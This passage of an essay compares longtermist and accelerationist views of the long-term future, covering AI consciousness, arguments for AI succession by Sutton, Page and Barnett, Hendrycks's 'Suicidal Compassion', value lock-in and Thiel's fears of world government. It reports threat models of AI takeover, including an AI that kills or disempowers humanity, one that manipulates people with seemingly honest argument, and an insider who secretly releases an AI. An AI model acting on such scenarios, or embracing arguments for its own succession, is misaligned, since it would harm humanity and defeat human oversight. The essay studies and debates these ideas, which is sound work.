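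In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no subjective experience. Such a being can't be at a disadvantage, since it does everything its conscious counterpart does. The founders must mean systems that work differently inside and perform worse as a result.

Intelligence may require consciousness. Consciousness may have evolved because it helped animals combine what they saw, heard and remembered into a single decision, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind has to do something similar. But even if animals needed experience to become intelligent, machines might not, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. If experience used energy and added nothing to performance, competition would remove it. England's papers don't resolve this, because their formulas contain heat, entropy and probabilities but nothing about experience. The founders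 give no other evidence, and there is not yet an agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

According to the same commenter, Verdon's reason for not expecting AI to kill everyone is that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But being bad doesn't make an outcome unlikely unless something selects for good outcomes, and evolution and markets select for survival and profit.

Even if the founders were right about zombies, that would rule out only the empty civilization. Competition could just as easily produce a third kind, with the same power and the same number of minds, most of them miserable. Verdon himself argues that pain evolved as a rough signal of threats to survival. A civilization that used pain to keep its workers alert might outcompete a kinder one, and it would be worse than the empty one.

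### Efficiency and small scales

Some alternatives to the Kardashev scale, such as Verdon's intelligence per watt, measure what a civilization does with its energy. A reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compared counting energy spent to judging programmers by the number of lines they write, when a good programmer often solves the problem with fewer. Efficiency matters to longtermists too, because a civilization that needed half as much energy per person could support twice as many people with the same star. The essay itself suggests a "thermodynamic GDP", which would count the number and complexity of the steps in which a system extracts useful work before its energy ends up as heat. A forest would score higher than bare soil on that measure, although both turn the same sunlight into heat. But nobody has worked out how to calculate it, and the empty civilization might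 score as well as the happy one.

The cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1998 to rank civilizations by the smallest things they can control. Kottke (2026), in *Going Small*, lists the levels:

| Level | What the civilization can manipulate |
|---|---|
| Type I-minus | Objects of about its members' own size |
| Type II-minus | Genes |
| Type III-minus | Molecules |
| Type IV-minus | Individual atoms, including complex artificial life |
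| Type V-minus | Atomic nuclei |
| Type VI-minus | Elementary particles such as quarks |
| Type Omega-minus | Space and time |

Humanity can edit genes, design molecules and move single atoms, though it can't yet build complex artificial life from atoms. Progress at these small scales depends more on laboratories than on harnessing stars, so the Barrow scale fits the history of computer chips and medicine much better than the Kardashev scale does. But the Barrow scale is no better as a guide to what is good, because the skills that let people repair a faulty gene could also let them build a deadly virus. Ord ranks engineered pandemics among the greatest dangers of this century.

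The futurist John Smart takes the idea of small scales furthest. In his transcension hypothesis, which he describes in Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser domains rather than spreading through the galaxy, and end up living in something like a black hole. They might then rank low on the Kardashev scale, and searches for waste heat across whole galaxies would find nothing. Those searches have found nothing so far, but that would also be the result if nobody were there. Unlike Kardashev and Barrow, Smart includes feelings and consciousness among the things he expects to increase. But this is a forecast of where intelligence is heading, and a civilization that wanted to follow it would still need a reason to think those feelings would be good.

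## May AI replace humanity?

An AI civilization could capture a star's energy even if no people were left alive. Verdon and bayeslord seem untroubled by this in the *Notes*, where they say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological "substrate", the material a mind runs on. Someone could accept this position and still want AI systems to live alongside people, or want people to move their minds into computers. The position is also compatible with AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI systems as the main bearers of civilization.

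Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's xAI, counts Verdon as a supporter of succession. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he quotes Verdon as saying that, for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe, "staying perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive. The quote shows that Verdon would let intelligence take other forms, but not that he wants people gone. Verdon has also called consciousness precious and supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Still, if he measures a civilization by its total intelligence, that measure gives him no reason to object when people disappear from it.

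Others have been blunter, some long before e/acc. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1987 that machines would surpass everything we know and call themselves our descendants, and thought people could be proud of them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has asked people to imagine AIs taking over and killing everyone, and then wondered whether it would really be bad if people were not "the final form of intelligent life". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hendrycks, Sutton said on another occasion that human extinction would be OK if people really were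 holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

Some accelerationists reject replacement. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology. Buterin, in the 2023 essay that introduced d/acc, hoped for a future in which people are more than pets and still have real influence over the world. He suggested connecting human brains more closely to computers as one way to get there.

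### Musk, Page and "speciesism"

In the New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, Google's co-founder Larry Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The psychologist Richard Ryder had coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals, and Peter Singer made it famous.

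Musk told the story again on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, has the fullest version. Musk said he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and had talked with him about AI dozens of times or more. At his birthday party in Napa Valley, in front of friends, he told Page they had to make sure that people, and not only machine consciousness, would still exist in the future. When Page called him a speciesist, Musk asked which team Page was on. Google had most of the best AI researchers at the time, and the money and computers they needed. Musk says he founded OpenAI as a non-profit to counterbalance it. Maariv's *חשבתי שאני יהודי*, an Israeli report on the interview, also links the insult to the founding of OpenAI.

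Musk describes the quarrel as the last straw, but accounts disagree about when it happened. The New York Times puts it in July 2015, five months before OpenAI's launch, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also wrote about an argument between the two men at a party in Napa, gives a kinder version of Page's view in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's account, Page calls digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expects it to turn out well if people let digital minds be free. This is a forecast as well as a moral claim, and someone could share Page's concern for digital minds but think the forecast reckless.

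Tablet's host, Liel Leibovitz, asked Musk on what grounds human consciousness is superior to a really advanced AI if God didn't create people in his image. According to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says there is a 'good chance' humans are created in...* (2026), Musk replied that there is a good chance God did. He then praised the human hand and said Tesla is building its Optimus robot "in our image. So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." This doesn't answer the question. A well-designed hand is no evidence of a superior consciousness, and if resembling its creator gave a being special worth, Optimus would have it too.

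In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk tweeted his hope that people weren't just "the biological boot loader" for AI. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. When Leibovitz asked him about this worry, Musk said, in the Huxiu translation, that he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. The factor could be a quadrillion, he said, if computers ran on even a small part of the Sun's energy. The arithmetic is plausible. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, and the Sun gives off 2.4 quadrillion times as much. With 1 per cent of the Sun's output, computers would need to be about 40 times as efficient as brains to reach his figure.

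Musk nevertheless wants people to stay, as a final safeguard. He argues that nobody knows how robust digital minds will be, whereas people are good at surviving on Earth. But this argument rests on people's usefulness to civilization, so it would no longer apply if AI systems turned out to be perfectly robust.

The future Musk likes best is the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people, help them flourish, and make most of the important decisions. He seems to expect something similar soon. According to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, Musk told The Economist that people would no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years. So Musk objects to human extinction, but he apparently accepts a form of succession in which AI becomes the main bearer of civilization.

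### Barnett's challenge to longtermists

Longtermists talk about extinction so much that one might expect all of them to take Musk's side. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argues that their usual case for delaying AI doesn't support it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the astronomical waste argument, reducing existential risk is worth almost any delay, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value.
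2. This is true of an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, since nobody would be left to settle the galaxy.
3. But an AI that killed or disempowered everyone could settle the galaxy itself, and its civilization might contain an enormous number of minds living good lives.
4. A utilitarian counts welfare equally, whoever has it. If a human future is worth H and an AI future is worth A, the asteroid costs H but the takeover costs only H − A.
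5. The case for delay therefore needs a further premise, that A is smaller than H.

Barnett suspects that most people accept this premise because they prefer the human species for its own sake, which a consistent utilitarian can't do. He thinks a takeover would be a disaster for everyone it killed. But delaying AI could also harm people alive today by holding up cures for their diseases, so he thinks the choice should depend mainly on their interests rather than those of trillions of possible descendants.

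He compares succession to the ordinary turnover of generations. In 120 years nearly everyone alive today will be dead and different people will run the world, and hardly anyone calls that a catastrophe. The comparison is fair when judging the value of the later civilization, but it describes a takeover poorly, because younger generations don't usually kill older ones to take what they have.

Longtermists had given the point some attention. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill separates AI takeover from other extinction risks because civilization would continue, and asks how good that civilization would be. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes already includes a future in which machines without consciousness replace people. Barnett complains that few longtermists have argued for the premise in any detail. He says effective altruists who write about AI consciousness more often argue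 that future AI systems will be conscious.

By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a small difference in value between a human future and an AI future would matter a great deal, because 1 per cent of an astronomical value is still astronomical. Barnett therefore needs to claim either that the two futures would be about equally good on average or that nobody can tell which would be better. He takes the second position. He thinks an AI civilization might be much better or much worse than ours and that, without evidence, people should suspend judgment.

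### Would the AI civilization be worth having?

Critics accuse Barnett of shifting the burden of proof, since the claim that a civilization of machines would be worth as much as ours is a strong one. If the machines felt nothing, A would be close to zero for anyone who cares about welfare, and nobody can rule this out. Many effective altruists accept functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. Functionalism allows for conscious AI, but it doesn't imply that the particular systems that took over would be conscious.

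Yudkowsky and Soares offer the most developed reply. It is hard to accuse them of speciesism, because they say they care about minds with nothing like a human body or human values, and they think people should build superintelligence one day. They would consider it a betrayal to create thinking machines and then enslave them. They want to stop now because they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone and leave nothing worthwhile behind.

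*Losing the Future* argues that things such as joy and friendship will last only if something wants them to. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played very well without pleasure or pain, and the paper guesses that consciousness is likewise unnecessary for the most efficient forms of thought. An AI that wasn't conscious would have no reason to become so, and a conscious one might remove its consciousness if it got in the way of its goals. The paper puts the chance that superintelligence will care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 per cent, and the chance that it will care about happy experiences lower still.

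Some longtermists fear a future in which AI has enclosed every star within 10,000 light-years in a Dyson shell, but there is no one to enjoy the result. A circle of that radius covers about 4 per cent of the galaxy's disc. If the region gave off 4 per cent of the galaxy's light, the AI civilization would have about 1.6 × 10³⁶ watts of power, just past Sagan's threshold for Type III.

This is a good answer to Barnett's claim that the uncertainty is the same in both directions. Human descendants would probably want there to be at least some happy lives. An AI with goals that nobody chose might want almost anything, and most possible goals don't involve anyone's happiness. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their goals may not be a random draw from all possible goals, and the pair concede that this training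 might produce an AI that values happiness. Human control wouldn't guarantee a good future either. People raise and kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, many of them in miserable conditions, mainly to keep meat cheap.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be dissatisfied even with an AI that valued happiness if it filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. They want varied lives and people who care about one another, so they could see a universe of maximum bliss as a tragedy.

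A different reply to Barnett is that human survival matters in itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar view in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent, highly intelligent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that if someone insisted on weighing the aliens' case impartially, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", which is nearly what Musk asked Page.

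Barnett would answer that loyalty to a species is as arbitrary as loyalty to a continent. He suggests replacing "human values" in these arguments with "North American values" to hear how they sound. But most people think some partiality is reasonable. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, though she may not set fire to the stranger's house. Similarly, people could refuse to hand the world over to AI systems and still owe them decent treatment.

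Longtermists can't use the astronomical number of future lives to support an argument from loyalty, because they can't add up 10²⁴ lives impartially and then count only the human ones. Someone whose loyalty to humanity leads them to oppose its replacement by AI may have an excellent reason to delay AI, but not an astronomically strong one, so they have to weigh it against the harm delay would do to people now alive.

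### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September 2026, Hendrycks uses the same logic to argue that utilitarians inside AI companies are a greater danger to humanity than accelerationists are. Utilitarians can promote their views openly because they sound kind, whereas accelerationists sound callous, which puts employers and the public on guard. Michael Druggan, for example, announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

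He starts with a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick used against utilitarianism. A "utility monster" gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian ought to give it everything. AI systems might become utility monsters if they could feel more pleasure per watt than people do. A utilitarian would then have to prefer a cosmos full of blissful AIs to one with people in it, and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

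The best evidence that anyone thinks this way comes from philosophers. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, calls such minds "super-beneficiaries" and says that a world populated by them would have much more total well-being. It also warns that a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity, and considers a compromise that gives them 99.99 per cent of all resources and people the rest. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output alone is nearly two billion times the energy humanity uses today. He argues more convincingly that nobody can control events precisely enough to guarantee people that share.

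He also reports that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If people vanished and happy AIs inherited the galaxy, only the hx-risk would have come true. Barnett relies on this distinction. Some longtermists clearly had it in mind, but drawing it didn't commit them to being content with human extinction.

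The evidence about the companies is thinner. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates about the whole profession, but Hendrycks uses them to support a claim about its leaders. He then lists friendships, marriages and shared houses that connect senior people at Anthropic, including Karnofsky, to effective altruism, and says that effective altruists hold leading positions on AI alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence of influence, but people can know MacAskill without wanting AI to replace humanity, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse extinction.

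Two of his examples come closer to supporting the charge. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than people to get moral questions right. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", though he was comparing AI with a single human dictator. Neither proposes killing anybody. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep people in charge, and suggests that a utilitarian employee might see this as locking in human values and secretly defy the vote by releasing an AI. That could happen, but an employee with almost any strong conviction might do the same, including an accelerationist who feared government control.

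A commenter on the EA Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* objected that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction, and that a utilitarian could easily want people to stay in control, since AI systems might have no welfare or might suffer. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes where it leads, and added that slave owners would have disliked where it led too.

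Another, more practical reply was that anyone who wants a universe of flourishing AIs must first learn how to give an AI the right goals, because a misaligned one would pursue whatever goals it happened to have. Until then, utilitarians and people who simply want to survive have the same reason to be careful. Someone else answered that an AI might look after its own welfare very well while wiping out humanity. Even so, an impartial utilitarian who rushed would be taking an enormous gamble. Hendrycks's worry becomes more serious later, if AI systems come to seem trustworthy and happy while most voters still want people to be in charge.

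Hendrycks proposes replacing utilitarianism with "eigenism", in which people weigh the welfare of others by how closely connected to them they are. This explains why parents may put their children first. But a commenter who had looked at the eigenism paper said it gave the family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks also wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" as AI takes over more of AI research. It would be simpler, and less like a test of belief, for companies to make sure that no single employee can release a powerful system.

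### When the replacement is still an extinction

Torres argues that if all people died, humanity would be extinct even if a good successor took our place. Neanderthals, likewise, are extinct even though another kind of human took over their land. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from "final" extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. An organization that promises to prevent human extinction may mean only final extinction, and its supporters ought to know which kind it means. Torres sees the goal of creating posthumans to replace us as a kind of "pro-extinctionism", the view that our species should die out.

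Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early deaths that people didn't choose. Longtermists usually add a further loss, all the value that the future would have contained, and a flourishing AI civilization could make up for most of that. Torres denies that there is a further loss, since nobody would be left to suffer it. On this view, the deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad whether or not a wonderful civilization followed. This reply to Sutton doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

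But on Torres's view, nothing bad happens if people freely choose to let humanity die out and nobody suffers. Torres considers a case in which a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, and humanity fades away over 120 years. The same would apply if people had fewer children in each generation while AI systems took over their work, until the last person died in comfort. Someone who finds that future sad has to believe, as Williams does, that humanity is worth preserving even when its end harms nobody. It would also be hard to check that people had chosen freely, because an AI much cleverer than its audience could make manipulation look like honest argument.

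## Bad values or stagnation made permanent

Humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still lose most of its future. Longtermists worry that whoever controls the technology will use it to make bad values or their own power permanent, while accelerationists worry that governments frightened of AI will end growth for good. Both fear lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or power become very hard or impossible to change.

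### Why an AI regime might not end

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. Rulers have often tried to make their own values permanent. In the second century BCE the Han emperors made Confucianism China's official doctrine, and it kept that status, with interruptions, for about 2,000 years. MacAskill also worries about well-meaning people locking in their values. If well-meaning Europeans had done so in 1700, slavery might still be legal, and he thinks people today probably have serious moral blind spots too.

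*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information, and that institutions run by such AI could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The report claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely or good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends it as the best extended discussion of the subject.

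Values drift today partly because each generation learns them imperfectly from the last. Digital files needn't drift. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its goals in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and replaces the lost copies every January. It loses the goals only if all ten copies go in the same year. If the losses are independent, the chance of that is

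0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

per year, or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. A world war could destroy all ten at once, so the real risk would be higher, but more copies in more places would bring it down again.

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording is preserved, as when American judges reinterpret a clause of the Constitution that nobody has amended. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an institution could prevent this by also preserving a mind that understood the text. It could store an AI system, or a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, and run a fresh copy whenever a new question arose.

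AI could also free rulers from needing other people. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces let them pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. Machines built to obey would have attacked the marchers if ordered to, and a government with fully automated factories wouldn't need its citizens' work or taxes either. An AI ruler also wouldn't have to die. Stalin's successors denounced him within three years of his death, and China began dismantling Mao's economic system about two years after his.

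The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argued that totalitarian governments have struggled to survive next to freer and richer neighbours, and that a totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that explosive economic growth may make a global government more likely, and that its constitution could last an extremely long time.

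Lock-in could happen without a conquest, through commitments that people choose to make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes countries using AI to make irrevocable promises, such as to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating also hurt them. A religious believer might use future neuroscience to make it much harder to lose their faith. Some of these commitments could be useful, since a threat that nobody can withdraw may deter an attack. But if the people who made a commitment were mistaken, nobody could correct the mistake.

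### Reasons to doubt that it would last

A regime with an even chance of lasting 500 years, which is excellent by historical standards, has about a 0.14 per cent risk of collapse each year if that risk is constant. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be 2,000 times lower. To make a dictatorship last that long, AI would have to not only strengthen it but remove nearly every cause of collapse, including causes that nobody has thought of.

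Software also ages. Programmers patch large systems until they are too risky to change, and eventually replace them. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about this "rot", criticized Karnofsky's claim that a galactic civilization could stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is more thorough, but no one can test whether an institution would last a million years.

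Anyone who wanted to deliberately make particular values permanent would also have to know how to give them to an AI, which researchers can't yet do reliably. But an AI that took power with the wrong goals could preserve those goals by the same methods.

The best argument on the other side is that lock-in has to happen only once. If each new world order had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one of the next hundred did so would be 63 per cent. That is a good reason to take lock-in seriously over the long run, though it doesn't show that lock-in will happen this century.

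### Thiel's Antichrist

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord warn against the opposite kind of permanence, keeping humanity "in a static equilibrium". They argue that we would never have existed if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of "evolutionary forks". But those ancestral species no longer exist, so the comparison is less reassuring than they intend.

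Verdon believes that growing countries outcompete static ones. If he is right, stagnation could be permanent only if every country stagnated together and none could start growing again.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has put this fear in religious terms. In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he warned of an Antichrist who would rule a one-world state. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

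Thiel had explained the reasoning a year earlier, in a recorded conversation for the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now*. He likes a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist takes over the world, but he thinks the plot is flawed because it never explains why everyone submits. Thiel's answer is that people now fear nuclear weapons enough to do so. In his account, the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

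The argument doesn't need the theology. It goes roughly like this:

1. New technologies could destroy the world, so people will want someone to stop the dangerous ones.
2. Stopping them everywhere takes a world government with very effective police. For AI, Thiel thinks it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
3. Such a government would have no check on its power, because there would be "no outside left". He compares it to an East Germany that nobody could escape.
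4. Without new technology the economy would stop growing. People could then get richer only at one another's expense, and politics would become nastier and more totalitarian.

By this reasoning, stagnation and tyranny support each other. Thiel accepts that AI and other new technologies are dangerous, but he told the Hoover Institution that it is "even more dangerous not to do them". Canterel's *Fear and Loathing in San Francisco* quotes him as saying in the 2025 lectures that stagnation and existential risk "are complementary, not contradictory". *EA as Antichrist*, an EA Forum post that sets out his position in steps, includes the premise that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future. On that account, people should therefore accept more risk from new technologies in exchange for growth.

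Thiel's strongest point is that a world government would have nothing outside it. His argument about growth is less convincing. Japan has remained a peaceful democracy despite slow economic growth since the early 1990s, although the rest of the world kept growing, so its example doesn't show what would happen if growth stopped everywhere. He also argues that we should worry more about world government than about Armageddon because nobody else worries about it. That is a good reason to study the danger of world government, but it doesn't make that danger more likely.

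Thiel's description of his opponents is also partly wrong. Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, not all science, and Thiel was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel takes his account of global policing from Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys any civilization that discovers it, unless that civilization is unusually well governed. Bostrom argues that protection against every possible black ball would need much stronger policing and global governance. He also warns that both could go badly wrong, and says his argument doesn't settle whether to build them.

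Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the subject in the religious magazine First Things. In July 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that their Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. The resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's better objection is that nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist.

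### Longtermists fear stagnation too

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe and divides it into three kinds. Civilization might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off far below what it could achieve. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*. His examples of a permanent dystopia include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world that completely renounces technological progress, which he counts because some natural disaster would eventually destroy it.

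MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* to stagnation, and his argument there is one Verdon could have made. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stop to rest and can only reach safety by getting to the top. If technology stalled after people had learned to make deadly viruses but before they had learned to defend against them, the danger would last as long as the stagnation did.

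But MacAskill doubts that stagnation would last forever. He expects ideas to become harder to find and populations to shrink, either of which could stop growth for centuries. As long as the world contains many different cultures, though, one of them may eventually favour growth again, and that would be enough to restart it. Value lock-in would be harder to reverse, because the people in charge would be trying to prevent any change. Stagnation imposed by a world authority would be hard to reverse for the same reason, so the two fears overlap.

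Accelerationists and longtermists largely agree that endless stagnation under a world government would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely it is and whether limits on AI would lead to it. By longtermists' own arithmetic, a 20-year moratorium would lose almost none of the future's potential value. Verdon and Thiel worry that the officials in charge would never lift it.

### Each side's safeguard is the other's disaster

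| Policy | What its supporters hope for | What its opponents fear |
|---|---|---|
| Global control of AI | Nobody builds a system that escapes human control | The controllers stop progress, and nobody can remove them |
| A race with many competitors | Nobody gets enough power to rule the rest | Developers cut corners, and one of them or its AI takes over |

Choosing between these policies means comparing two risks of permanent disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world authority would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but would have a 3 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the authority is worth having because it lowers the total risk from 10 per cent to about 7. If the chance of tyranny is 8 per cent instead, the authority raises the total risk to about 12 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers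 well enough to settle the matter, but a longtermist who estimated a high risk of tyranny should side with Thiel on this point.

Whether a race would keep power spread out depends on how AI grows. Consider two companies that improve in the same way, with one six months ahead. If the abilities of both double every year, the leader always has 1.4 times the ability of its rival, which is close to the future Verdon expects. But if growth feeds on itself, as in Karnofsky's equation dY/dt = aY², then

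leader's ability / rival's ability = 1 + lead / (time left)

where "time left" is the time until the leader's growth would, on paper, become infinite. Five years before that point the leader has 1.1 times its rival's ability. One year before, it has 1.5 times, and one month before, 7 times. Physical limits would end such growth, and the rival might copy the leader's work, but for a while the gap could be enormous. In that case a race could produce the single dominant AI that Verdon most wants to avoid.

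MacAskill acknowledges that longtermists face a version of this problem too. To keep any one set of values from taking over, people may have to lock in some rules, such as freedom of speech and a limit on how much power anyone can gather. He calls this the lock-in paradox. A mild form of it already exists in countries such as Germany, whose constitution forbids any amendment that abolishes its basic democratic principles, and most people don't consider Germany less free for that.

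AI development can also slow down without a world government. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace at which models gain new capabilities, and that Altman and Musk publicly backed the call. Companies that slow down voluntarily can speed up again whenever they like, so this kind of slowdown is unlikely to lead to permanent stagnation, but it is also a weak safeguard. Thiel was not persuaded. In lectures in Nashville that autumn, he described regulation as a path to centralized control and, according to Tuddenham, said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

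### How long have bans and regimes lasted?

Ming China is the classic case of a civilization that abandoned a technology, and one of the best examples an accelerationist could cite. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some with more than 27,000 men, as far as East Africa. The court then stopped paying for them because they were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern border and many officials disliked the eunuchs who ran them. China sent out no more fleets on that scale for centuries. Jared Diamond argues in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that a single decision could halt Chinese exploration because China was politically united. He contrasts this with Columbus, who could ask one European court after another until Spain paid for his voyage.

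But the halt was neither complete nor permanent. Smugglers evaded the Ming ban on private overseas trade, in place since 1371, and the court relaxed it in 1567. The Portuguese had reached the Chinese coast by 1513, only 80 years after Zheng He's last voyage. Japan's shoguns similarly restricted foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. Both governments lasted a long time, but neither could stop the rest of the world from building better ships. A world government wouldn't face that pressure, so these cases support Thiel's point about the outside more than they support a general fear of regulation.

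Nuclear power shows how a technology can stall without a ban. American regulators approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Heavy regulation, which accelerationists blame, certainly raised costs, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Meanwhile, France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and China went from no power reactors in 1990 to nearly 60 by 2025. In 2024 Congress passed an act to speed up reactor licensing. A delay of more than 30 years is damaging, especially for the climate, but it is far from permanent.

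Controls on nuclear weapons have held up better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and the treaty against its spread has been in force since 1970. Inspectors visit declared nuclear sites, which doesn't require mass surveillance. The treaty has failed in places, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Still, it suggests that countries can restrict a dangerous technology for half a century without a world government.

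AI would be harder to restrict for that long. Making fuel for nuclear bombs still takes a large plant, and training the most powerful AI models takes a large data centre, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve. If that requirement halves every year, a limit set at a thousandth of what a dangerous system needs will stop working in ten years. The authorities would then have to ban smaller and smaller machines or give up. This makes Thiel's fear that controls would keep growing reasonable, but it also makes a ban less likely to last forever.

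None of these governments had the tools that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, which depend on very advanced AI. A government that stopped AI development before that level would still have to rule through people who age, quarrel and sometimes refuse orders, even with better surveillance than the Ming or the Soviet Union had. The greater danger is a government that forbids advanced AI to everyone else and keeps it for itself. A treaty that placed the same limits on governments as on companies, and let outside inspectors check both, would carry less of that risk.

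## Safety first or growth first?

A treaty that slowed AI would delay whatever AI makes possible, perhaps including the settlement of space. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, the delay is worth it if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Someone who wants to maximize growth would usually reject the treaty. Choosing between the two rules requires knowing how much would be lost by waiting and what people could do with the extra time.

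### The galaxies lost each year

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything that is currently within 16.5 billion light-years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. On a map that expands along with space, the radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

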